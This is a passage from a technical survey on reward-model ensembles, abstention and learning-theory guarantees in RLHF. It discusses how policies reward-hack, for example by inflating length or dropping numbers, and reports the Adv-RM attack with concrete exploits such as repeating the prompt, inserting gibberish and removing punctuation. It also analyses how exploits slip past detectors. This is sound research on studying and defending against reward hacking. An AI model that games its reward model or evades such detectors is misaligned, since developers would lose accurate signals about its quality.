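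Disagreement between reward models can be a misleading signal for abstention. The formula for fitting reward models uses only differences between scores, so two models can agree on every comparison and still give the same answer scores of 2 and 7. Comparing those raw scores would make the models appear to disagree strongly. *Helping or Herding?* addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a total of zero, which gives all the models roughly the same baseline.

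### Errors that every member shares

The same paper, by a team at Google, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion than Coste and colleagues. At each model size, the team pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they learned from. For each task, it then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

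When one reward model overrated an answer, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. With the largest reward models on a summarisation task, the summaries these ensembles selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Such ensembles require a lot of compute because each member must be pretrained separately.

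Even ensembles of reward models missed some obvious exploits. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half the policy's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims tends to contain fewer mistakes. In each case, the ensemble's members shared the same bias, so their scores did not reveal the exploit.

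*Helping or Herding?* attributes this to how ensembles extrapolate. If people slightly prefer the longer summaries in the data, every member learns that length is good and gives a very high score to a summary far longer than any in the data. Members' scores tend to differ on close calls but agree, with unjustified confidence, on outputs unlike the training data, which are the outputs a policy moves towards.

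Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem into formulas. Suppose that the error of each of $J$ reward models is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u$, all independent of one another. Then

$$\text{variance of the average score's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

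The shared error adds to the error of the models' average but not to their disagreement. If five models have a large shared error ($\mathrm{Var}(c) = 1$) and small individual errors ($\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.1$), their expected disagreement is only 0.08, but the error of their average has a variance of 1.02. If they have no shared error and $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is 2, disagreement rises to 1.6, but the error variance of the average falls to 0.4. A reward model that abstained when disagreement was high would therefore answer in the first case, where the average is less accurate, and abstain in the second.

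Adding members to the ensemble doesn't help much either. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth about 1.7 independent reward models, and even a very large ensemble is worth no more than two.

Better statistics can't extract the shared error from the scores either. If five models all give an answer 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.1 with a shared error of 0.8. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding a shared error requires further assumptions or evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels. One outside judge is not quite enough, because its own random errors look exactly like an error that all the models share. Two outside judges with unrelated errors solve this, and they are most convincing if they work in different ways, for example if one is a program that checks answers and the other is a separate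 language model.

Before he made his proposal, Gleave had found in a 2022 study with Geoffrey Irving that an ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

### Searching for outputs that split reward models

Disagreement may still be useful in extreme cases. The attacking policy in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, whose method is called Adv-RM, looks for outputs that one reward model rates highly and another rates very low. If $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from the other, the attacking policy earns

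$$\begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x),\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the first reward model's average score for the starting model's answers to the prompt. $C$ is large enough that an output scoring below this average always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. Rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because the policy could then learn to produce excellent answers that one model rates as good and the other as superb. With $\lambda$ above 1, the policy gets the most reward for outputs that the second model rates as terrible.

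The team attacked three reward models. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the attacking policy's answer to another answer but the judge preferred the other. Four people judged 50 answers per attack method without knowing which method produced them, and two large language models judged the attacks on 128 prompts.

| Reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | A typical exploit |
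|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out all punctuation |

Ordinary RLHF is a much weaker attack. When the team trained a policy against each reward model for three times the optimal duration, people confirmed only 18% to 24% of the results as successful attacks. Most of the policy's answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

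These exploits are crude enough that anyone reading the answers would notice them, so the 24% in the table is worrying. For one reward model, Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people saw, perhaps because that reward model is also built on a Llama model. A developer who sends doubtful outputs to a stronger language model for a second judgment, as Xu and colleagues do, should probably choose one from a different family than the reward model.

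The exploits barely transferred from one reward model to another, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is encouraging for ensembles of reward models from different developers. But the method finds only exploits on which the two models disagree, so its results can't show how many exploits the models share. The paper acknowledges that the method may miss outputs that all the models overrate.

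The team also measured whether disagreement predicts quality, using a larger reward model to supply the true scores. For ordinary outputs, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement carried almost no information about quality. For the attacking policy's outputs, it was −0.70, so greater disagreement went with clearly lower quality. Part of that correlation is built in, because the policy targeted outputs that the second model rated low. The contrast still favours abstaining over a general penalty. Subtracting a small amount from every score in proportion to disagreement adds noise to the scores of ordinary outputs, whereas a reward model that abstains only when disagreement is extreme leaves those scores unchanged.

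Adv-RM retrains the reward model on adversarial outputs instead of teaching it to abstain. The team paired about 1,000 of the attacking policy's outputs with normal answers to the same prompts, labelled the normal answers as better, and retrained the reward model on these pairs. They didn't need human labellers, because the attacks succeeded so often that the labels were nearly always right. After two rounds, the attack no longer found exploits. In later RLHF with the retrained models, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, and training was more stable than with an ensemble. In the test with known true scores, the policy's peak quality improved only slightly. The method took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

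Outputs like these could also provide the abstention labels that ordinary comparison data lacks. Labelling them "bad" assumes that any answer on which reward models differ so widely is poor. That was true of gibberish and missing punctuation, but it might not be true of an original proof. Training the reward model to abstain on them would avoid this assumption, but humans would have to label whatever it declined to score.

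### Measuring how unusual an output is

Since ensembles fail far from their training data, another approach is to measure that distance directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this with a single reward model. The reward model's early layers turn each output into a long list of numbers, and Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict this list for typical outputs of the policy. The second network predicts badly for outputs unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score. This method needs no human labels and roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring.

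A penalty for unusual answers was tested by drawing 512 answers to each question from a small Llama model and selecting one. On grade-school mathematics, selecting by the reward model alone gave the right answer 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer draws. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 draws to 81.1%. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the reward model alone got only 1.7% right, and adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%. The second network, which supplies the penalty, had learned only from the mathematics questions, so its signal carried over to a new subject to some extent.

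The details make this less impressive as a way of detecting exploits. On the reasoning problems, ignoring the reward model and picking the least unusual answer got 22.1% right, twice as many as the combination. The same happened on a harder mathematics test. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from typical answers being correct more often, and from overruling a weak reward model. Favouring typical answers is sensible when a question has one right answer, but it would penalise originality in open-ended work. Nobody in these experiments trained a policy against the penalty, and given how other detectors have fared, a policy might learn to write exploits that look typical.

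Other recent research concerns what to do with an uncertainty estimate once one has it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. The policy then trains on the cautious score

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the distribution. The three rules of Coste and colleagues are special cases or approximations of this formula. For a very large $\beta$ it gives the average and for a very small one the lowest score, and cutting the formula off after its second term gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. For the exploit with scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the cautious score is 0.70 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.50 at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula shows what each rule takes for granted,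 but it is only as good as the distribution. If all the scores in it are too high, so is the result.

Caution at one stage of training may also not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines policies that developers train first on fixed data and then on fresh outputs. The paper reports that when reward hacking comes from unfamiliar outputs, keeping a policy closer to its starting model in the first stage does not make it safer in the second. It argues that a cautious first stage can make the hacking worse.

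### How far a 95% catch rate goes

Suppose that someone did build a good detector. Let one in every 1,000 of a policy's outputs be an exploit, and let the detector catch 95% of exploits. Best-of-n selection discards the outputs on which the reward model abstains and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains. Suppose also that any exploit that gets past the detector scores higher than every honest answer. If the draws are independent and each is an uncaught exploit with probability $p$, the chance of at least one among $n$ draws is

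$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each draw succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ draws reaches 95% when $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, or about $3/p$. Without a detector, $p$ is 0.001 and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws. With the detector, $p$ falls to 0.00005 and the number of draws rises to about 60,000.

Those numbers are easier to compare with RLHF when converted to KL divergences. Best-of-n selection moves the policy at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats from its starting point.

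| Exploits caught | Uncaught exploits per million outputs | Draws for a 95% chance of one | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.0 nats |
| 80% | 200 | 15,000 | 8.6 nats |
| 95% | 50 | 60,000 | 10.0 nats |
| 99% | 10 | 300,000 | 11.6 nats |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3,000,000 | 13.9 nats |

The detector that catches 95% makes the search take 20 times as many draws, which adds $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats. That is useful protection for someone who actually selects among independent draws. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor to draw and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With that many draws for a prompt, the search would almost certainly find an exploit without the detector, and would still have a 46% chance of finding one that gets past it.

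The assumption of independence matters. For the same overall rate, if exploits occur on only a tenth of prompts, they are ten times as common on those prompts, and 6,000 draws are enough to find one that the detector misses. A detector may also miss one kind of exploit entirely and catch all the others, in which case the 95% figure is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular prompt.

Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption altogether, because each success changes what the policy produces next. If the policy produced one output for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, 31 would be exploits, and one or two of those would get past the detector. Training then makes those more common, and the solution of the RLHF objective shows how small a reward advantage is enough to offset the detector. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, an exploit that scores 0.3 points higher than an honest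 answer has its odds multiplied by $e^3$, or about 20, which cancels the detector's effect. With a lead of one point, the uncaught exploits would grow from 50 in a million outputs to about half of all outputs. Reinforcement learning also tends to move the policy much further than 3 nats from where it started. Most of Coste and colleagues' runs ended somewhere below 150 nats, although they calculated that figure differently from the one for best-of-n selection.

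False alarms add to the work of reviewing abstentions. If the detector also flags 1% of honest outputs, a pass through the same prompts at first produces about 340 abstentions, of which only 29 are exploits. People or a stronger model would have to judge all 340.

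## What can be proved for learners that may abstain

A detector's measured catch rate can collapse once a policy trains against it, so developers would prefer a guarantee that holds whatever the policy produces. Learning theory offers some such guarantees. They apply to much simpler learners than neural networks, but they show what abstention can achieve in principle and how many labels it requires.

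### VC dimension and the cost of robustness

Suppose people approve an answer whenever headings take up no more than a certain share of its text, and a learner has to find this limit from examples. An answer with 10% headings could be approved or rejected, depending on the limit. If we add an answer with 30% headings, only three of the four ways to label the pair are possible, because any limit that allows 30% also allows 10%.

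The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Learning theorists say the rules "shatter" such a set. Rules with a single limit have a VC dimension of 1. Rules that approve inputs between two limits have a VC dimension of 2, since they can't approve the outer two of three inputs and reject the middle one.

If the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension. In the twenty-feature example, the rules that reject any answer with a forbidden feature have a VC dimension of 20. If every combination of features can have its own verdict, the VC dimension is 1,048,576. Gleave's linear and exponential cases therefore differ partly in how rich a class of rules the reward model has to learn.

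An adversary can make learning even harder. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied learners that must always answer, even when an adversary can replace each test input with any of a set of permitted alternatives. They proved that every class with a finite VC dimension remains learnable, but the learner may have to use a rule from outside the class. For one class with a VC dimension of at most 1, no number of labels is enough for a learner that must choose a rule from the class.

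*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates this result and describes the number of labels as sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. That many labels are enough for one particular learning method, but the result does not prove that every method needs exponentially many. It therefore neither proves nor refutes Gleave's suspicion about exponential scaling.

### Arbitrary test inputs that the learner sees in advance

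*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary choose any test inputs. A learner that must answer every input has no defense, because the adversary can find one input on which it errs and submit it a thousand times. A learner that may abstain still needs to see the test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to answer, because the repeated input may look ordinary on its own and be detectable only because it is repeated.

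The protocol has three steps:

1. The learner receives $n$ random inputs with correct labels and chooses a rule $h$ that fits them all.
2. The adversary takes $n$ fresh random inputs and replaces as many as it likes. It knows $h$, the labelled examples and the learner's algorithm.
3. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides where to answer with $h$ and where to abstain.

For the third step, Goldwasser and colleagues designed an algorithm called Rejectron. It searches for a rule from the same class that agrees with $h$ on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. When Rejectron finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest of the batch. It stops when no such rule is left.

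Suppose the approved examples have up to 20% headings, the rejected ones have 60% or more, and $h$ puts the limit at 40% when the true limit is 30%. The adversary fills the batch with answers that have 35% headings, which $h$ wrongly approves. A rule with a limit of 30% fits the labelled examples just as well and disagrees with $h$ on all these answers, so Rejectron abstains on them.

This works in general because the correct rule fits all the labels, so it is always a possible rival. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that Rejectron would answer, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ there and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also can't abstain too often. Each rival removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rivals. None removes a labelled example, so if the VC dimension is low, they rarely remove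 other random inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and whatever the adversary does, two numbers are both at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The two rates to keep low are the share of the batch that the learner answers wrongly and the share of the original random inputs on which it would abstain. For a VC dimension of 10, getting both below 10% takes about 32,000 labelled inputs, and getting both below 1% takes about 4.6 million.

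Some of this data requirement is unavoidable, because for certain classes any learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labelled inputs and as many test inputs, compared with about $d/\varepsilon$ labels when there is no adversary. That is a lot of data when $\varepsilon$ is small, but the amount grows only in proportion to the VC dimension $d$, and the option to abstain rules out exponential growth in this setting.

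The setting also resembles RLHF, where developers can sample many of a policy's outputs before scoring any of them. An exploit that training has made common would show up as a cluster in the batch. A reward model that scores each output separately misses that cluster.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of the whole batch, which is weaker than limiting selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong. If the learner abstains on 90% of the batch and answers 5% of it wrongly, half of its answers are wrong.

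It also limits abstentions only on the original kind of input. For a new kind, Goldwasser and colleagues show that

$$\text{abstention on new inputs} \;\le\; \text{abstention on original inputs} + \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A training step with a KL of 0.02 can therefore raise the abstention rate by at most 10 percentage points, so this bound, like Greenblatt's argument, favours small steps.

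Imperfect labels also weaken what can be guaranteed. If even the best rule in the class gets a share $\eta$ of the labels wrong, no learner can be guaranteed to keep its errors and abstentions together below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. With 1% of labels wrong, that is on the order of 10%, and InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons. Rejectron also relies on a procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, and training a neural network is not guaranteed to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues did test a simple version on handwritten letters. It was trained only on lower-case letters, and when the test set also contained capitals, it abstained mostly on the capitals and stayed accurate on the rest.

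### Adversarial inputs in a random stream

Reward models often have to score outputs as they arrive. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that sees one input per round for $T$ rounds. Before each round, an adversary either chooses the input or lets it be drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or abstains without knowing which happened, and then sees the correct label.

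The adversary can insert as many inputs as it likes. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was random rather than inserted.

The simplest strategy is to abstain unless every rule that fits the labels so far gives the same answer. In the headings example, the learner abstains when the share falls in the gap between the highest that people have approved and the lowest they have rejected. It never makes a mistake. It also seldom abstains on random inputs, because among $n$ of them, only the nearest one on each side of the true limit could have fallen in the gap if it had come last. The chance of a wrongful abstention on the $n$th random input is therefore at most $2/n$, which adds up to fewer than 20 expected wrongful abstentions in 10,000 rounds. If the learner had to answer every time, the adversary could keep forcing mistakes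 by choosing inputs inside the gap.

The cautious learner abstains too often on slightly richer classes. Suppose people approve answers of 50 to 100 words and answers in one other narrow range, which rarely comes up. Until the learner has seen an answer in the second range, it has to abstain on nearly every unfamiliar length, since any of them might lie in that range. Goel and colleagues suggest risking a few mistakes instead. If the nearest shorter and longer answers seen so far got the same verdict, the learner gives that verdict too. Each mistake reveals a range or a gap that it didn't know about, so with two ranges it makes at most two mistakes.

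Their main algorithm applies this idea to any class of finite VC dimension. Let $V$ be the set of rules that fit the labels so far, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh random inputs. A high value means that the labels still leave a great deal open. When an input arrives, the learner works out what $\rho_k$ would become under each of the two possible labels:

- If both values would be at least 60% of the current one, it abstains.
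- Otherwise, it gives the label with the higher value. If that turns out to be wrong, $\rho_k$ falls below 60% of what it was.

The algorithm starts with $k = d$ and moves to the next lower $k$ whenever $\rho_k$ becomes negligible. Every mistake shrinks $\rho_k$ by a fixed factor, so there can't be many mistakes. The algorithm rarely abstains on random inputs because, for most of them, at least one of the two labels would shrink $\rho_k$ considerably.

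Goel and colleagues proved that the learner makes at most $d^2 \log T$ mistakes and $6d$ wrongful abstentions in expectation, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $T$ is the number of rounds. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 wrongful abstentions, even if the adversary inserted 900,000 of the inputs.

### When the learner doesn't know what ordinary inputs look like

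To compute $\rho_k$, the learner must know the distribution of the random inputs. Otherwise, its only evidence is a history that the adversary has contaminated. Goel and colleagues could handle this case only for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for rules shaped like rectangles, and their bounds grew with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that growth of this order is unavoidable, even for a VC dimension of 1. In its construction, the rounds fall into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs. One secretly chosen block is the random one and the adversary supplies the others, so an abstention has about a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of being wrongful. Each block contains about $\sqrt{T}$ different inputs, only one of which has a positive label, so an answer has a similar chance of being wrong.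 Whatever the learner does, its expected total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions over $T$ rounds is at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

Later work extended the guarantees to all classes of finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. Yu and Blanchard (2026) did so first, in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, then gave a learner that can trade mistakes for abstentions. For any $0 \le \alpha < 1$, it makes on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions, and they proved that no learner can improve on this for every class. The last two rows of the table balance the two kinds of error.

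| Distribution of random inputs | Result | Mistakes | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Goel and colleagues | $d^2 \log T$ | $6d$ |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | about $3.5\,d \log T$ | 2 |
| Unknown, VC dimension 1 | Goel and colleagues | order of $\sqrt{T \log T}$ | order of $\sqrt{T \log T}$ |
| Unknown, insertions fixed in advance | Yu and Blanchard | order of $T^{3/4}$ | order of $d^2 T^{3/4}$, times logarithms |
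| Unknown, insertions fixed in advance | Blanchard and colleagues | order of $\sqrt{dT}$ | order of $\sqrt{dT}$ |

For a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the second row gives about 480 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions. If the distribution is unknown, the figure is $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 3,200, and it grows tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

A policy in training adapts its outputs to the reward model, so they aren't fixed in advance. The results for a known distribution allow for an adversary that adapts in this way. When the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues have a guarantee only for classes with extra structure, such as linear rules. For linear rules on $p$ measurements, the bound contains the factor $p^5$, which is ten billion when there are 100 measurements. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether a comparable guarantee is possible for every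 class of finite VC dimension.

Even so, abstention can help. Edelman and Goel gave a learner for linear rules on two measurements whose total error grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. Earlier researchers had shown that without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can prevent anyone from learning such rules robustly. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker in the earlier result only has to cause an error on one chosen input. Edelman and Goel count total errors, so an attack that uses many inserted examples to cause one error adds little to their count.

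### Why detection is easier here

Tramèr's reduction showed that detecting adversarial inputs takes about as many labels as classifying them robustly, whereas these theorems give learners guarantees that are impossible without abstaining. The results are compatible because the learners get different information. Tramèr's detector applies a fixed rule to one input at a time and must not give a wrong label anywhere near an ordinary input. Rejectron sees the whole batch, so it can label a single output with 35% headings but abstain on a thousand such outputs. Goel and colleagues' learner may give wrong answers near ordinary inputs, but it gets the correct label afterwards, so the same exploit doesn't keep working.

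Neither learner has to identify the adversarial inputs. Goel and colleagues point out that answering an inserted input correctly is as good as abstaining on it. This supports a narrower version of Gleave's idea, in which an overseer can learn when to abstain with a reasonable number of labels if it compares many outputs at once or keeps receiving correct labels.

Edelman and Goel note that estimating the shattering probabilities in the obvious way would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $d$ is the VC dimension. With 1,000 rounds, a VC dimension of 10 and an exponent equal to $d$, the computation would need $10^{30}$ samples.

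### Which labels the learner sees, and whether they are correct

All the guarantees for streams assume that every label is correct, even on inserted inputs, and the main theorem for batches also assumes correct labels. For a reward model, this means assuming that no output ever deceives the person who labels it. The learner for streams discards every rule that contradicts a label, so one approval obtained by deception can eliminate the correct rule permanently. In Rejectron, such an approval would mean that the correct rule no longer fit all the labelled examples, so it could not act as a rival to $h$. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) covers random label noise, whereas the errors caused by deception are not random.

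Labels also arrive at different times than in RLHF. Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner no labels for the test inputs. In the stream, the learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it answered. Goel and colleagues observe that their guarantee still holds without labels after abstentions if the distribution is known. Blanchard and colleagues prove something similar for an unknown distribution.

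An abstaining reward model would be in the opposite position, because people would label only the outputs on which it abstained. These algorithms keep mistakes rare by learning from each one, but nobody would correct the reward model's mistakes, so an exploit that got a high score once could keep getting it. The cautious learner needs labels only for its abstentions, because it makes no mistakes, but for most classes it abstains far too often.

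Developers could get around this by having people check a random sample of the scored outputs. The known-distribution learner of Blanchard and colleagues changes its set of rules only after a mistake, so a mistake that nobody notices leaves the learner unchanged. If people check 1% of its answers, it makes on average 100 mistakes for each one they notice. The 480 mistakes in the example become at most about 48,000 in a million rounds, which is still under 5%. This works only if the checks are random and the policy can't tell which outputs people will check.

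### Agents that ask a mentor

Greenblatt limited his argument to low-stakes settings, in which a few hundred mistakes do no lasting harm. Other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold in settings where a single mistake may be irreversible. Their agents act in the world instead of scoring outputs, and they ask a mentor what to do when they are unsure.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that imitates a demonstrator in an environment that never resets. There is no separate training phase, so the agent's actions have consequences while it is still learning. The agent keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's actions. It takes each possible action with a probability equal to the lowest that any leading candidate assigns to that action, and asks the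 demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose one leading candidate gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives each of them 50%. The agent takes the first action with probability 50%, takes the second with probability 30%, and asks in the remaining 20% of cases. If the candidates agree completely, it never asks. Cohen and colleagues proved that its requests become rare over time. They also bounded the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been in charge throughout. The agent therefore does not need a definition of disaster, as long as the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause one.

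The proof requires the true model of the demonstrator to be among the candidates. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that methods of this kind also have to compute the weights, which is often impractical in complex environments. An ensemble of neural networks is the obvious substitute, and taking the lowest probability resembles taking an ensemble's lowest score. But the members of an ensemble can all share an error, and then the agent wouldn't ask.

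Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations call for similar actions, so they don't need candidate models of the world. At each of $T$ steps, their agent either acts or asks the mentor. An action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all $T$ steps without catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

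They first proved that if an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. For example, the possible situations might be divided into 1,000 sections, each with its own correct action. If the agent has asked about only a few sections, it has to guess in the others. If it makes a million guesses, about half of them wrong, and a wrong guess carries an average 1 in 4,000 risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-125}$.

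A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited complexity. The agent weights the policies in this class by how well they match the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of the better ones. It also asks if the current situation is far from every situation in which the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake cheap. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, then apart from constants and logarithms,

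$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{requests} \approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

Both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as $T$ grows, but the speed depends strongly on $n$. The figures below are for a million steps.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 997,000 |

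Neural networks describe each input with thousands of numbers. With that many, the bound permits the agent to ask on practically every step and still guarantees almost nothing.

Other assumptions of the theorem also fit neural networks poorly. The class of policies must have a finite VC dimension, and the agent has to keep a weight for every policy in a list that approximates the class. Even for a VC dimension of 10, which is far lower than that of neural networks, and an accuracy of 1%, the bound on the length of that list is about $10^{36}$.

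The theorem also holds against an adversary who chooses situations freely only for classes so simple that a learner can cope with any sequence of inputs. Even rules with a single limit are not simple enough. For other classes, the situations have to stay spread out, with none much more likely than under a uniform distribution. A policy trained against a reward model breaks this condition when it concentrates on the few outputs that score highest.

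## Whether abstention saves human labels

In Gleave's proposal, a person has to supply the verdict whenever the reward model abstains. Abstention could still reduce the total number of labels. In ordinary RLHF, people label many inputs that the reward model would have judged correctly anyway. If the reward model can detect where it is unsure, people could label only those inputs.

### Requesting labels only where they add something

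In the headings example, the cautious learner abstains only where the limits that fit the earlier labels disagree. A label for any other answer would add no information. If the learner requests a label whenever it abstains and at no other time, it ends up with as much information as a learner that received every label.

The learner abstains so rarely on random inputs that, on average, it would request fewer than 29 labels for a million of them.

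El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, found that this connection is general. A perfect selective classifier may abstain but never answers wrongly, and an active learner chooses which labels to request. Let $V_t$ be the set of rules that fit the first $t$ labels, and let $\mathrm{DIS}(V_t)$ be the set of inputs on which those rules disagree. As *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains, the best perfect selective classifier answers exactly when the rules all agree, so its coverage is $1 - P(\mathrm{DIS}(V_t))$. An active learner that requests labels only where the rules disagree therefore expects to request

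$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(V_{t-1})\big) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(1-\text{coverage}_t\big)$$

labels for $N$ random inputs. Any proof that coverage rises quickly is then also a proof that active learning needs few labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener used this to prove an exponential saving for linear rules when the inputs form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. "Exponential" here means that halving the error rate takes a fixed number of extra labels, whereas an ordinary learner would need about twice as many labels as before.

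The saving disappears if coverage stays low. If a reward model kept abstaining as often as Jung and colleagues' judges did on summaries, people would have to label almost half of all outputs no matter how long training continued. El-Yaniv and Wiener also assume that some rule in the class fits every label, which is not true of human preferences.

### When people's verdicts are close to a coin flip

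Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019) extended the link between abstention and active learning to noisy labels. But when people are almost evenly split on an output, developers need many labels to find the majority view, however well they choose their queries. If 51% of people would approve an output, developers need about 6,800 labels for that one output to have a 95% chance that most of the sample approves too. If 50.5% would approve, they need four times as many. In 2006, Kääriäinen used a similar example to prove that active learning cannot give exponential savings in general.

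Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) proved in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* that abstention removes the obstacle. They count each abstention as slightly less than half an error, such as 0.49, because a random guess is wrong half the time. In the example, even the best verdict is wrong for 49% of people. Abstaining counts as the same amount of error, so the learner no longer has to find out which verdict is best.

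Let $\tfrac12 - p$ be the cost of an abstention, so that $p = 0.01$ in the example. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's error rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, their learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\theta}{p^2}\,\log^2\!\Big(\frac{d}{p\,\varepsilon\,\delta}\Big)$$

labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient. To see what $\theta$ measures, take all the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of inputs. Together, they disagree with one another on at most a share $\theta r$. For a single limit on a line, $\theta$ is 2, because those rules all lie close to the best limit on one side or the other.

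When the target error $\varepsilon$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels that learners without abstention may need grow a hundredfold, while the $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ factor for learners that can abstain grows only about 2.3-fold. However, their label count also includes a factor of $1/p^2$, which is 10,000 when the penalty for abstaining is 0.49, so abstention saves labels only at error targets far below $p$. With a penalty of 0.4, $1/p^2$ is 100, and the saving begins at a higher error target.

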